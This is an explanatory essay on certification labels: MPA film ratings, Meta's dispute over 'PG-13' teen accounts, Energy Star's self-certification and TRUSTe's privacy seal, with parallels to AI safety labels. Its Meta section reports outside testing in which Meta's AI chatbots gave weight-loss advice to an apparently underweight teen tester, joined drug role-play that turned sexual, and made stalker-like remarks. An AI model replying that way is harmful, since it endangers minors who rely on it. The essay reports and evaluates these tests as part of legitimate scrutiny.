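MPA members must release their films with a rating. The producer of *Whispers in the Dark*, a Paramount thriller, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Honey, I Had to Shrink My Movie* (1992) that the studio had to re-edit the film to protect a $30 million investment. An independent distributor could have released the same film unrated.

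An MPAA member could still arrange for another company to release a film. When the ratings board gave Larry Clark's *Kids* an NC-17 in 1995, Miramax, which Disney owned, set up a separate company to release it. MGM had done much the same with *Blow-Up* in 1966 to get around the Production Code.

Releasing a film unrated can also limit its audience. Mubi, the distributor of Ira Sachs's *Passages* (2023), rejected an NC-17 for the film, which is about a gay couple whose marriage falters when one of the men has an affair with a woman. Sachs would not cut it or appeal. TheWrap's *Is It Time to Retire the NC-17* reported that theaters as far apart as Omaha and Helena, Montana, booked it, but more than a dozen states had no screenings scheduled. At that point it had made $172,609. Earlier unrated films also earned little. Lee (2010), in *Are unrated horror movies the new 3-D*, gives $404,000 for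 Lars von Trier's *Antichrist* and $135,000 for the Holocaust documentary *A Film Unfinished*. *Hatchet II*, a horror sequel, averaged fewer than ten people per screening on its opening weekend.

Sandler writes that people in the business commonly believed an unrated film would face fewer obstacles than an NC-17 one. These unrated films grossed less than *Shame*, but that doesn't disprove the belief, because most of them were small and *Shame* had a studio's marketing. A fair test would require releasing the same film both unrated and with an NC-17 rating.

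Some distributors released one version in theaters and another in stores. Steven Monroe, who directed the 2010 remake of *I Spit on Your Grave*, went through seven rounds with the board. He told Dread Central (*I Spit on Your Grave to Receive Unrated Theatrical Release*) that the last two were only to get an R-rated version for chains that might otherwise refuse to stock the DVD. The film was to open in theaters unrated.

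Distributors still release some films unrated. CinemaBlend's *Peter Dinklage's Toxic Avenger Movie Is Apparently Too Extreme* reported in 2025 that the remake of *The Toxic Avenger* would open without an MPA rating.

Releasing films unrated leaves parents with less information than the MPA intended. Unrated films include both a documentary about the Warsaw ghetto and the slasher film *Hatchet II*, so parents learn almost nothing from a missing rating. The MPA can use trademark law to stop a distributor from using a rating falsely, but not to make it use one. An AI developer can likewise release a model without a label if it dislikes the tier the model would receive under somebody else's scheme.

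Streaming has made it even easier to bypass the rating system, since a film that skips theaters usually needs no MPA rating. Netflix used television's TV-MA label for mature films such as *Cuties* (2020). But its *Blonde* (2022), about Marilyn Monroe, was rated NC-17. According to Sandler, Netflix wanted Academy Awards, which required a theatrical run, and, as an MPA member since 2019, had to release its theatrical films with ratings. He also thought Netflix was using the rating as publicity, much as distributors of X-rated films once had.

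According to TheWrap, six films received an NC-17 in the ten years before August 2023, but only two of them, including *Blonde*, received it in the last five of those years. At least two more have received the rating since then, *Maya & Samar* in 2025 and a director's cut of Ken Russell's 1971 film *The Devils* in 2026.

### Why R became the ceiling

These numbers fit well with Sandler's account of the 1970s, in which the studios and theater owners made R the highest rating a Hollywood film would normally carry. If the studios had chosen R as their limit for commercial reasons, a more respectable name for the category above it would not have persuaded them to use that category. Many directors' contracts already required them to deliver an R. The Los Angeles Times noted in 1990 that the studios could keep those clauses but had lost their excuse for them.

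The major studios kept avoiding the NC-17 rating. Universal had released *Henry & June* with it, and the head of the studio's film division had praised the new rating as one that could "work with honor". But by early 1992 Universal's chairman was telling TIME that NC-17 films "do not fit into our main business plan". Paramount edited *Sliver* (1993) to get an R, and Oliver Stone did the same with *Natural Born Killers* (1994).

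John Fithian, the president of the theater owners' association, gave a different account in 2012, saying that no studio had yet released a big, serious commercial film with an NC-17. Ethan Noble, a consultant who had guided hundreds of clients through the ratings, said he had never advised anyone to accept one. Theaters were waiting for an NC-17 film worth showing, while film-makers wanted to see that theaters would show such films.

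The order of events gives each side some support. The R clauses were older than NC-17, which favors Sandler. But Blockbuster announced its refusal a year before Universal's chairman made his remark, so studios that avoided NC-17 in 1992 were also responding to a market that had already closed to the rating. Major studios did not avoid it entirely, however. Fox Searchlight, which belonged to a major studio, released Bernardo Bertolucci's *The Dreamers* with an NC-17 in 2004 and *Shame* with the same rating in 2011.

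Critics of the rating wanted the MPA to divide the category. Ebert had proposed keeping X for hard-core films and adding an A for serious adult ones. In 2012 Bernard suggested a new adult rating that would exclude exploitative pornography. Joan Graves, who ran the rating board, gave the Los Angeles Times the MPA's usual answer, that it did not want to judge art. Christianity Today reported that Valenti had similarly objected in 1990 that an A beside the X would force the MPA to separate pornography from erotic art.

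The MPA's reply has some force, because a certifier has to apply its standard evenly, and it is hard to write a standard for artistic merit that a rejected film-maker could not attack in court. The MPA had just been sued over two X ratings. Still, the board made fine distinctions elsewhere, such as between PG and PG-13, and Graves said the MPA had discussed dividing R into a harder and a softer rating. The board could have drawn a line by how explicit a film was, without judging its artistic merit.

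The existing line between R and NC-17 was also not very clear. The board gave *Blue Valentine* (2010) an NC-17 for an oral sex scene without nudity, and an appeals panel later reduced it to an R. *Black Swan*, released the same year, had a scene of about the same length and received an R. Officially, violence or drug use can earn an NC-17 as easily as sex can, but TheWrap found that only seven of 77 films released with an X or NC-17 had received it for violence alone. The count of 77 seems to leave out many of the Xs of the early 1970s. Valenti told TIME that violence came in many forms but "with sex there are only so many positions" when asked why *Damage* had needed cuts while the far bloodier *Basic Instinct* had an R.

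Because most NC-17 ratings were given for sexual content, audiences had reason to read the label as a warning about sex, regardless of the MPA's definition. D'Addario doubts that an A rating would have done better, since the MPA had already tried a new label and the old stigma had attached to it.

### Nobody needed to steal NC-17

Outside use did stop, and there is no well-known case of a producer putting a false NC-17 on a film. This is weak evidence that registering the mark worked, because pornographers had little use for the rating and might well have left it alone even if it had been unregistered. They sold their films on video, where customers recognised X and XXX as labels for pornography. The MPA had also said in 1990 that film-makers could rate their own films however they liked as long as they avoided its marks.

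The mark also would not have kept out a pornographer who was willing to pay. NC-17 has no upper limit on content, so a hard-core film would have met the standard, and the rule against discriminatory refusal would have made it hard for the MPA to turn the film away. In 2007 the ratings board gave the rating to *Marie and Jack: A Hardcore Love Story*.

Distributors had a reason to misuse the R rating, because it got films into theaters and shops that refused anything stronger. In 1981 Troma Entertainment, a distributor of low-budget exploitation films, reissued a 1976 film as *Bloodsucking Freaks*. The film is about a theater troupe that tortures women on stage. Troma's Lloyd Kaufman has recalled that the board would approve only 54 of its 91 minutes for an R, and that Troma released the full version with an R anyway. The MPA sued, and Troma settled by publishing an apology in The Hollywood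 Reporter.

The Grindhouse Cinema Database's *Bloodsucking Freaks/Fun Facts*, a page on a fan site, gives a slightly different version. In it, Troma obtained the R for a cut print and then sent theaters the uncut one, and the switch came to light when a woman complained that the film had upset her child. Both accounts are less reliable than a court record, but they agree on the false R and the lawsuit. In Kaufman's version, the MPA sued for copyright infringement, but a trademark claim is more likely because copyright doesn't protect a single letter.

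In a similar case, the MPA gave *I Spit on Your Grave* (1978) an R, and the producer then added rape scenes that would have earned it an X. He kept using the R. The MPA tried to stop him, and the dispute was still unresolved in early 1984. The producer eventually removed some of the most explicit material, and the MPA restored the rating.

In both disputes, the distributor wanted to show a stronger version of the film than the one the board had approved. A rating therefore means little unless someone also checks that the version shown to the public is the one the board rated. The same problem could arise with AI, since a developer might sell a different model from the one it tested.

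The MPA controls the everyday use of its ratings through contract. According to the Motion Picture Association, it issues rating certificates on condition that all advertising for the film follows its rules, including how the symbol appears on posters. A distributor that breaks the rules has breached a condition it accepted, so the MPA does not first have to prove that anyone was confused.

The MPA has also opposed people who tried to register similar names for other products. In the leading case, Respect Sportswear applied to register RATED R SPORTSWEAR for clothing, and the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board sustained the MPA's opposition on April 13, 2007 (USPTO, *OG Notices*, 2007).

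The board gave dominant weight to the fame of "Rated R," according to TTABlog's *TTAB Finds "RATED R SPORTSWEAR" Confusingly Similar to the Famous "RATED R"* (2007). The MPA had rated more than 20,000 films since 1968, 61 percent of them R, and 95 percent of people in a 2004 survey knew of the rating system. The board also found that the two names were highly similar, and that clothing was related to films because studios promote films with T-shirts and caps.

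John Welch, the trademark lawyer who writes the blog, thought the reasoning was weak in places. The board assumed that clothes and films reach buyers through the same channels, which he called a mistake of law. It also relied partly on a few companies that had registered one name for both films and clothing, a method that Welch noted could link clothing to almost anything. He suspected that the board was eager to find confusion to avoid deciding the MPA's other claim, dilution. The ruling still binds later panels of the board, but an appeal might have gone differently.

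The MPA won some other oppositions with little resistance. In 2003 it defeated an application for RATED G after asking for a default judgment, and in 2019 it defeated RATED F FOR FUNNY after asking the board to sanction the applicant for failing to hand over evidence. According to Docket Alarm, a database of legal filings, another applicant lost the name THIS IS RATED, for seminars and talk shows about faith, family and finances, after a decision by the board.

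In October 2023 the MPA also opposed RATED LUX. LUX is not a film rating, so the MPA argued that "RATED" followed by a short second word was enough to suggest that somebody had reviewed and graded the clothes. Yet under its own certificate for RATED G, the MPA claims no exclusive right to the word "rated" apart from the whole mark.

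## Meta's use of PG-13 for teenagers' accounts, 2025-26

Two years after opposing RATED LUX, the MPA challenged a much larger company, Meta, over its use of the PG-13 rating. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, announced in October 2025 that it would filter what teenagers see on Instagram by the standard of PG-13, which warns parents that a film may not suit children under 13. The MPA had not rated anything on Instagram, and Meta had not contacted it about the plan.

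This dispute is closer to AI safety labels than a dispute over clothing is, because Meta was describing software that sorts posts automatically. It also promised that its AI chatbots would meet the same standard when they talked to teenagers.

### From "guided by" to "inspired by"

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that it would place everyone under 18 in a revised default setting, which they would need a parent's permission to leave. Meta already hid sexually suggestive and graphic posts from teenagers, and it would now also hide posts with strong language, some risky stunts and marijuana paraphernalia. MediaPost's *Motion Picture Association Warns Meta To Stop Using 'PG-13' Ratings* quotes the central promise, that the accounts would "be guided by PG-13 movie ratings by default". Meta said it had reviewed its rules against the film ratings because it wanted to follow "an independent standard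 that parents are familiar with", according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Adds PG-13 Filters to Boost Teen Safety*. Meta's chatbots would avoid replies that would "feel out of place in a PG-13 movie".

Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, disputed the announcement the same day. On October 28 the MPA sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it "immediately and permanently disassociate" both the teenagers' accounts and its AI tools from the rating system (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*).

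Meta rewrote the announcement on December 19. It replaced "guided by PG-13" with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added that it had not worked with the MPA. Meta and the MPA announced an agreement on March 31, 2026, and its terms took effect on April 15. The announcement is still online, now titled *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025).

### What each side argued

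The MPA's lawyers called Meta's claims "literally false and highly misleading". The parents on the MPA's rating board watch each film in full and discuss it in context, and film-makers can appeal against their decisions. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*, the MPA argued that Meta could not be "guided by" the rating because it did not follow this process and seemed to rely heavily on AI. This objection would apply even if Instagram's filters made no mistakes.

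The MPA also argued that if parents were unhappy with Meta's automated sorting, they would start to doubt the film ratings as well. Something similar had happened to the X rating, when people outside the MPA shaped what the public took it to mean.

Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, replied that the company had "never claimed Instagram content would be assessed by the MPA's ratings board". He wrote that parents already knew what PG-13 meant and that Meta wanted to give them a better idea of what their children would see. The company maintained that its references to the rating were accurate and made in good faith. It also maintained that they were nominative fair use, because it named the rating only to refer to it.

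Meta's rules for teenagers' accounts did not closely match the PG-13 rating. Engadget's *The MPA tells Meta to stop using PG-13 to describe teen accounts* pointed out that Instagram's rules were supposed to keep all sexually suggestive content from teenagers, although PG-13 films often contain it. A parent who took the label literally would have expected a more permissive filter than the one Meta described.

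### How a court might have decided

No court ruled on any of this. The MPA never sued, and the agreement left the legal questions open.

Several facts favored the MPA on likely confusion. Meta had used its exact mark, and the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board had already found in the sportswear case that "Rated R" was famous. Parents supervise their children's use of both films and Instagram, which makes the two more closely related than films and sportswear. Stone's reply did not fully answer the confusion argument, because confusion about affiliation is enough under the Second Circuit's ruling on the CISSP credential. The MPA could have argued that parents thought it had approved the scheme or advised on it, without having to show that they thought its board was rating Instagram posts. It would still have needed evidence, probably a survey, and neither side made any public.

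Meta is based in California, where courts would apply the Ninth Circuit's three-part test for nominative use. The first part, whether Meta could easily have identified the rating without naming it, probably favors Meta. The December wording shows that Meta could avoid "PG-13", but "movie ratings for ages 13+" is a clumsier way to refer to the same thing. The second part, whether Meta used the name only as much as necessary, is harder for Meta. It needed the name to explain how it had revised its rules, but it also put the name in the headline. The third part, whether Meta suggested endorsement, is its weakest. "Guided by" and "independent standard" both suggest an outside body, and Meta stated only two months later that the MPA had no role.

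The October wording was therefore vulnerable to a legal challenge, though the MPA could not have been sure of winning. A plainer sentence, such as "we compared our rules with the published criteria for PG-13", would probably have survived one, as would most of the December version.

The phrase "literally false" comes from false-advertising law, which the Lanham Act treats separately from infringement. A court that finds an advertisement literally false will normally presume that it misled people. The MPA would have struggled to prove that "guided by" was literally false, since a company can follow published criteria without convening a panel of parents. But Meta had also said that teenagers would see content similar to that in a PG-13 film, which is a factual claim. A court would have needed evidence of what the filters let through before deciding whether that claim was true.

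### What the agreement changed

The MPA listed the terms in *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 when describing the accounts and to carry a disclaimer, with a shorter version for tight spaces. The disclaimer states that the MPA did not work on the settings, does not endorse them and does not rate anything on Instagram. It also states that Meta drew on the MPA's public guidelines and that Meta's moderation systems differ from a ratings board.

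Meta also softened one substantive claim. In October it told parents that teenagers would see content similar to that of a PG-13 film, but the rewritten announcement calls this Instagram's "goal". The MPA did not list this change among the terms, and Meta may have made it in December.

The filtering did not change. Meta said in the joint announcement that it had reviewed its policies against film criteria and applied them by default, and that this was "not changing". In April it extended the settings to more countries, and Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) describes the same filters in nearly the same words. Chatbots should now avoid replies that would feel out of place "in a movie rated for ages 13+". Meta still says it aligns its policies with an "independent standard" and calls the default setting a "13+ content rating". The disclaimer that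 corrects this wording is at the bottom of the page, where readers may miss it.

The MPA protected its label well. It got its main change of wording 52 days after sending the letter and a formal agreement in five months, without a lawsuit. Its dispute with the producer of *I Spit on Your Grave* had lasted years. But that producer needed the R to get into theaters, while Meta could switch to "13+" and lose almost nothing. Meta also had bigger legal troubles over teenagers, including two jury verdicts against it in the last week of March over harm to young users. A company that depended on a label for its sales might have fought much harder.

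Parents could not learn from the agreement whether the filters worked, because neither side had to test them. The MPA had no reason to ask for tests, since Rivkin did not want parents to "conflate the two systems" and checking Instagram's filters would have linked them.

### Tests before the new settings

Outsiders had already tested Instagram's protections for teenagers, with poor results. Arturo Béjar, who once led child-safety work at Meta, tested its safety tools in March 2025 using test accounts. That summer, Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify his findings, covering 47 of the 53 tools on Meta's list. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) judged 64 percent of the tools ineffective and found that 17 percent worked as Meta described. Fairplay is an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter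 regulation, but the tests followed a published method that others could repeat.

That project mostly tested tools, such as limits on who can send messages. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* looked at what Instagram recommended. Five volunteers aged 18 to 22 set up test accounts for teenagers, followed mainstream accounts about health, fitness and dieting, and watched their feeds for two weeks in the spring of 2025. Instagram recommended sexual content to all five. A reporter repeated the test for The Washington Post's *Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts* (2025) and got worse results. Five accounts are too few to estimate how often teenagers see sexual content, but enough to show that Instagram's filters at the time did not reliably block it.

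For the chatbots, the main evidence comes from Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews media for families. It published an assessment on August 28, less than seven weeks before the PG-13 announcement. Its testers used teenagers' accounts to talk to Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, and to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* gives examples:

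- A character gave more weight-loss advice to a tester who claimed to be down to 81 pounds.
- Characters joined in role-play about drugs, which sometimes turned sexual.
- One character told a tester that it had seen her "in the hallway".
- Meta AI agreed when a tester asked whether to eat a flower that looked delicious.

By then Meta had improved its filtering of sexual role-play, but the testers found that the filters still missed some. Common Sense Media did not report how often any of these failures occurred, so its findings cannot serve as a baseline for measuring later improvement.

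### Tests after the new settings

Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again in November 2025, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while Meta was still introducing the new settings. It used teenagers' accounts and concluded that the chatbots were unsafe for mental-health support, with systematic failures on conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. Because these conclusions covered all four products together and only mental health, they provide little evidence about whether Meta's chatbots had reached the level of a 13+ film.

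Meta commissioned the only test that compared Instagram with films. Alice, a company formerly called ActiveFence, tried to get mature content past the filters and compared what it found with a competitor's app for teenagers and with films rated 13+. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reported that accounts in the default setting saw 68 percent less mature content than accounts on the competitor's app, and that accounts in the stricter setting, which parents can choose, saw 96 percent less. The mature content that did get through was less intense than the content of the films.

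Alice's evaluation is evidence in Meta's favor, but it has several weaknesses. Alice based its definition of mature themes on Meta's own guidelines, and in *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) it described the project as a "collaborative effort with Meta". The result is a percentage relative to a competitor that Meta did not name, so parents cannot tell from it how much mature content a teenager will see. In Movieguide's *Is Instagram Actually Safe for Teens Now?*, Bark, which sells parental-control software and so has its own interest in the matter, compared the arrangement to a restaurant that pays a critic and edits the review before publication. Bark also objected that Alice had not examined private messages or what happens when a child lies about their age.

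Alice found that Instagram had let teenagers interact with a few accounts it should have blocked, and that its rules covered "subway surfing" but not "car surfing". Meta fixed both faults before publication, and Alice retested the account blocking and found that it worked. The test improved the product, but it is a poor substitute for an outside audit.

Meta's surveys of parents cannot show whether the new settings helped. In September 2025, before the announcement, most parents surveyed in the US and UK found fewer than 2 percent of posts recommended to teenagers on Instagram inappropriate. A survey at the end of April 2026 also found fewer than 2 percent, but it covered Facebook posts and parents in four countries.

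A more independent test came out in June 2026. The Cybersafety Research Center, also run by New York University and Northeastern, examined whether 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use them. Its researchers reported in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* that 51 failed. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* gives a failure rate of 66 percent for Instagram's 29 features.

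That is close to the 64 percent from 2025, but the two projects tested different lists by different criteria, so the figures don't show whether Instagram got better or worse. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and argued that some features had seemed to be missing only because nothing had triggered them. This may be true of the warning screens on sensitive posts, which would not appear if the feed contained no such posts. It does not explain why, when a child's test account began typing "eating disorder", Instagram suggested deliberate misspellings that could get around its restrictions. Meta had written in October that it was working on misspelled search terms.

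The June researchers tested features but did not measure what appeared in teenagers' feeds. No independent group seems to have repeated the five-account experiment under the new settings, so the comparison with films still depends on the test that Meta commissioned.

### The auditor in the states' settlement

That may change because of a lawsuit unrelated to the MPA. A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that its features drove compulsive use by children and that it misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the deal. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company must keep teenagers in 13+ content settings "inspired by movie ratings criteria and parent feedback". Meta chose the comparison with movie ratings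 itself, but a court can now enforce it.

Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of attorneys general will also jointly choose an outside auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Fortune (2026) reports that the audit will last five years and that New Mexico won a ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, which the national settlement lacks.

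Parents may not see much of what the auditor finds. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

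## Energy Star and TRUSTe: registered marks awarded without checks

The MPA's raters watch a film before it gets a PG-13, but the owners of two other well-known American labels granted them for years with little checking, even though they controlled who could use them. The U.S. government owns Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances, and a San Francisco company called TRUSTe issued a privacy seal for websites.

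### How manufacturers certified their own appliances

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 to help people find efficient computers and monitors. The Department of Energy (DOE) joined it in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 60 kinds of product and over 40,000 models. To earn the label, a product generally had to be 10 to 25 percent more efficient than the federal minimum.

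A manufacturer first signed a partnership agreement with one of the agencies and promised to follow Energy Star's rules. It then sent in a form for each product, reporting the energy use and certifying that the product met the specification. Makers of compact fluorescent bulbs also had to submit results from an accredited independent laboratory, but refrigerator makers could use their own figures. After that, the agencies relied largely on competitors to report cheating, although EPA tested some high-volume products already on sale.

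The label was worth money to manufacturers. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with the Energy Star label or a similar DOE designation. Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) reported that Congress had also put nearly $300 million of stimulus money into state rebates for buyers of Energy Star products. Senator Susan Collins of Maine asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to find out whether a dishonest company could get the label.

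### Twenty invented products

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test run from June 2009 to March 2010. Investigators posed as four manufacturers that consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before they had an approved product. Nobody from the program called them or visited their addresses.

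The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. The program approved 15, rejected two, and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. The investigators described a dehumidifier as 20 percent more efficient than the best one on the program's list. An official asked whether the figures were correct and accepted their emailed confirmation. Two of the fake companies received purchase inquiries from real businesses because the program listed them as partners.

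Jonathan Meyer, an investigator, told Graham in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the team began with fairly common products and moved on to odd ones when the common ones met no real scrutiny. One was a gas-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold" and a description that read "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". An automated system checked the energy figures, which were plausible, and EPA officials said that probably no one had read the description. The program also approved a room air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

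Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested their fan, but an official checked with the institute and rejected the fan. The light bulb failed because no designated laboratory had certified it. The program approved the air cleaner after the investigators left the space for a safety laboratory's file number blank and wrote in an email that the product met the standard. They never got an answer on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights. The rule requiring outside testing worked only when an official confirmed that the test had taken place.

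According to Green Building Advisor, an EPA official argued that the approvals had not harmed consumers because nobody could buy the products. This argument has some merit, because GAO gave its products specifications that met the program's requirements on paper and did not examine the tests of products already in shops. Its results show how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many labeled appliances fell short.

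Some evidence did concern real appliances. EPA's inspector general reported in 2007 that nothing showed that self-certification was effective. In January 2010 the manufacturer Haier settled with DOE over four freezer models that, because of a defective part, may have used more energy than the company had reported. DOE also ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some of its refrigerators, and LG went to court over how they should be tested.

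### Outside testing

In December 2009, three months before GAO's findings came out, EPA published a plan for approved laboratories and trade organizations to test most kinds of product before they got the label. The alarm clock therefore probably sped up the change more than it caused it. *Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reported that Collins was preparing her own proposals.

GAO reviewed the program again in 2011, after it had introduced third-party certification. Manufacturers complained about the rising cost of testing, and some were considering participating less. Some partners also objected to a pilot program that would single out the most efficient products, because it would create two classes of Energy Star product and might devalue the ordinary label. GAO recommended that EPA consider creating an independent review of its adverse decisions.

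These complaints suggest that the checks had become real, since most manufacturers had paid nothing for testing when the program accepted their claims unchecked. The evidence is indirect, though, because GAO does not seem to have submitted a second batch of fake products to test whether the new checks could catch them.

### A privacy seal that visitors could click

TRUSTe began as a nonprofit in 1997. It sold websites a seal that they could display if their privacy practices met its requirements, such as telling visitors how they used personal information and giving them a choice about it. A site had to put a version of the seal on its privacy policy page, and visitors who clicked on it reached a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the seal was genuine. These details come from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Complaint* (2015) against the company. The link helped prevent unauthorized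 use of the seal, because a site that merely copied the image would have had no confirmation page.

Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School studied whether websites deserved their seals in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009). He had circulated a draft in 2006. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages sent to each address. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-up ads and links to bad sites. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed the company's tests.

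He compared about half a million of the most-visited websites:

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also remained when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

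The size of the gap depends on which sites are compared. Edelman also traced TRUSTe's membership over time and found that 3.4 percent of all 1,554 sites holding the seal in January 2006 were untrustworthy. That is still higher than 2.5 percent, but much less than double it.

### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong websites

Edelman explained the result by adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the offerer least wants. Insurers worry, for example, that bad drivers want more car insurance than good drivers do. Similarly, a website that plans to send its users junk mail has a strong reason to want a seal that makes it look trustworthy. A well-known, honest company needs the seal less because people already trust it. If the certifier barely checks applicants, both can buy the seal, and the dishonest site may gain more from it.

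Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives a test for whether a seal is informative. Seeing one should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data the inequality ran the other way. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

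Edelman argues that companies kept paying for the seal because users learn slowly and some never learn. TRUSTe's early members included trustworthy companies that gave the seal a good reputation, and later applicants could profit from that reputation until users caught on. If so, the quality of the members should have fallen over time. The share of untrustworthy sites among those with a seal rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006.

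That trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Dishonest sites that had closed by then could not be tested, which may make the early lists look cleaner than they were.

TRUSTe also depended on fees from the sites it certified. In his 2006 blog post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that such certifiers earn nothing for turning an applicant away. By his account, TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years and had not concluded that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

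### TRUSTe's defense

TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog that its checks were rigorous. It said that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every site that earned it had to make changes first. The company also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It admitted that its own program would err toward rating companies as trustworthy, but said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way.

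The objection about privacy is fair. Edelman acknowledged that a site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. He used SiteAdvisor's tests because he thought users saw the seal as a sign of good business practices in general. His study therefore shows that the seal misled people who read it that way, but not that the sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

TRUSTe was less convincing about the four bad members Edelman had named. It said two had left the program and a third had been on its public list only because of a database error. The fourth, which made tracking software, still had its seal and would have to submit that software to a new certification program. In a comment under the post, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, said some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out. A certifier with strong checks would have depended less on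 an outside critic to find them.

Edelman found better results for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which evaluated applicants more closely. Only three of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy. But the difference from other sites was not statistically significant, so the figures do not prove that sites with the stricter seal were safer.

### The annual reviews that TRUSTe skipped

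TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every member each year. The FTC, which can act against deceptive claims, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times from 2006 to January 2013. TRUSTe had also required members to state in their privacy policies that it was a nonprofit. The FTC's second charge was that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying some members that had not removed the statement. Some policies still contained it in the fall of 2013.

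The FTC and TRUSTe announced a settlement in November 2014, and the commission made it final the following March. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order required it to pay $200,000 to the Treasury and to report in more detail for ten years on its program for children's websites. Until at least March 2035, the order also bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it evaluates companies, how often it reviews them, or its own corporate status.

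TRUSTe (2014) said that the missed reviews were less than 10 percent of those due, that they affected only clients with multi-year contracts, and that it had fixed the process. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that over 90 percent of those clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year. The lapse therefore looks less like abandonment of the program, but TRUSTe had promised yearly reviews, and visitors could not easily tell which sites had missed one. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed sites had broken the rules, so the size of the harm is unknown.

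In 2017 TRUSTe also settled allegations by New York's attorney general that it had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for other companies' tracking technology, according to the law firm Hunton. The company, by then called TrustArc, replied in *A Children’s Privacy Certification Program for Protecting Kids’ Privacy* that the inquiry covered a period before the FTC's order took effect.

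The FTC's order mostly concerned what TRUSTe said about its reviews. It did not require annual reviews of ordinary websites, so TRUSTe could have complied by checking them every other year and saying so. That would have made its claims more accurate without making the seal a better sign that a site was trustworthy.

### Why Energy Star was easier to repair

Energy Star's owner was publicly funded and did not depend on fees from manufacturers, so it lost no income when it rejected a product. Even so, the program accepted manufacturers' figures for most products for 18 years. EPA officials told GAO that limited resources had forced them to be selective about testing products already on sale.

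It also helped that laboratories can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. Independent laboratories already existed, and competitors tested each other's appliances and complained. Consumer Reports and DOE's inspector general found, however, that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate the results. Privacy is much harder to test, because a website can change what it does with personal information the day after a review.

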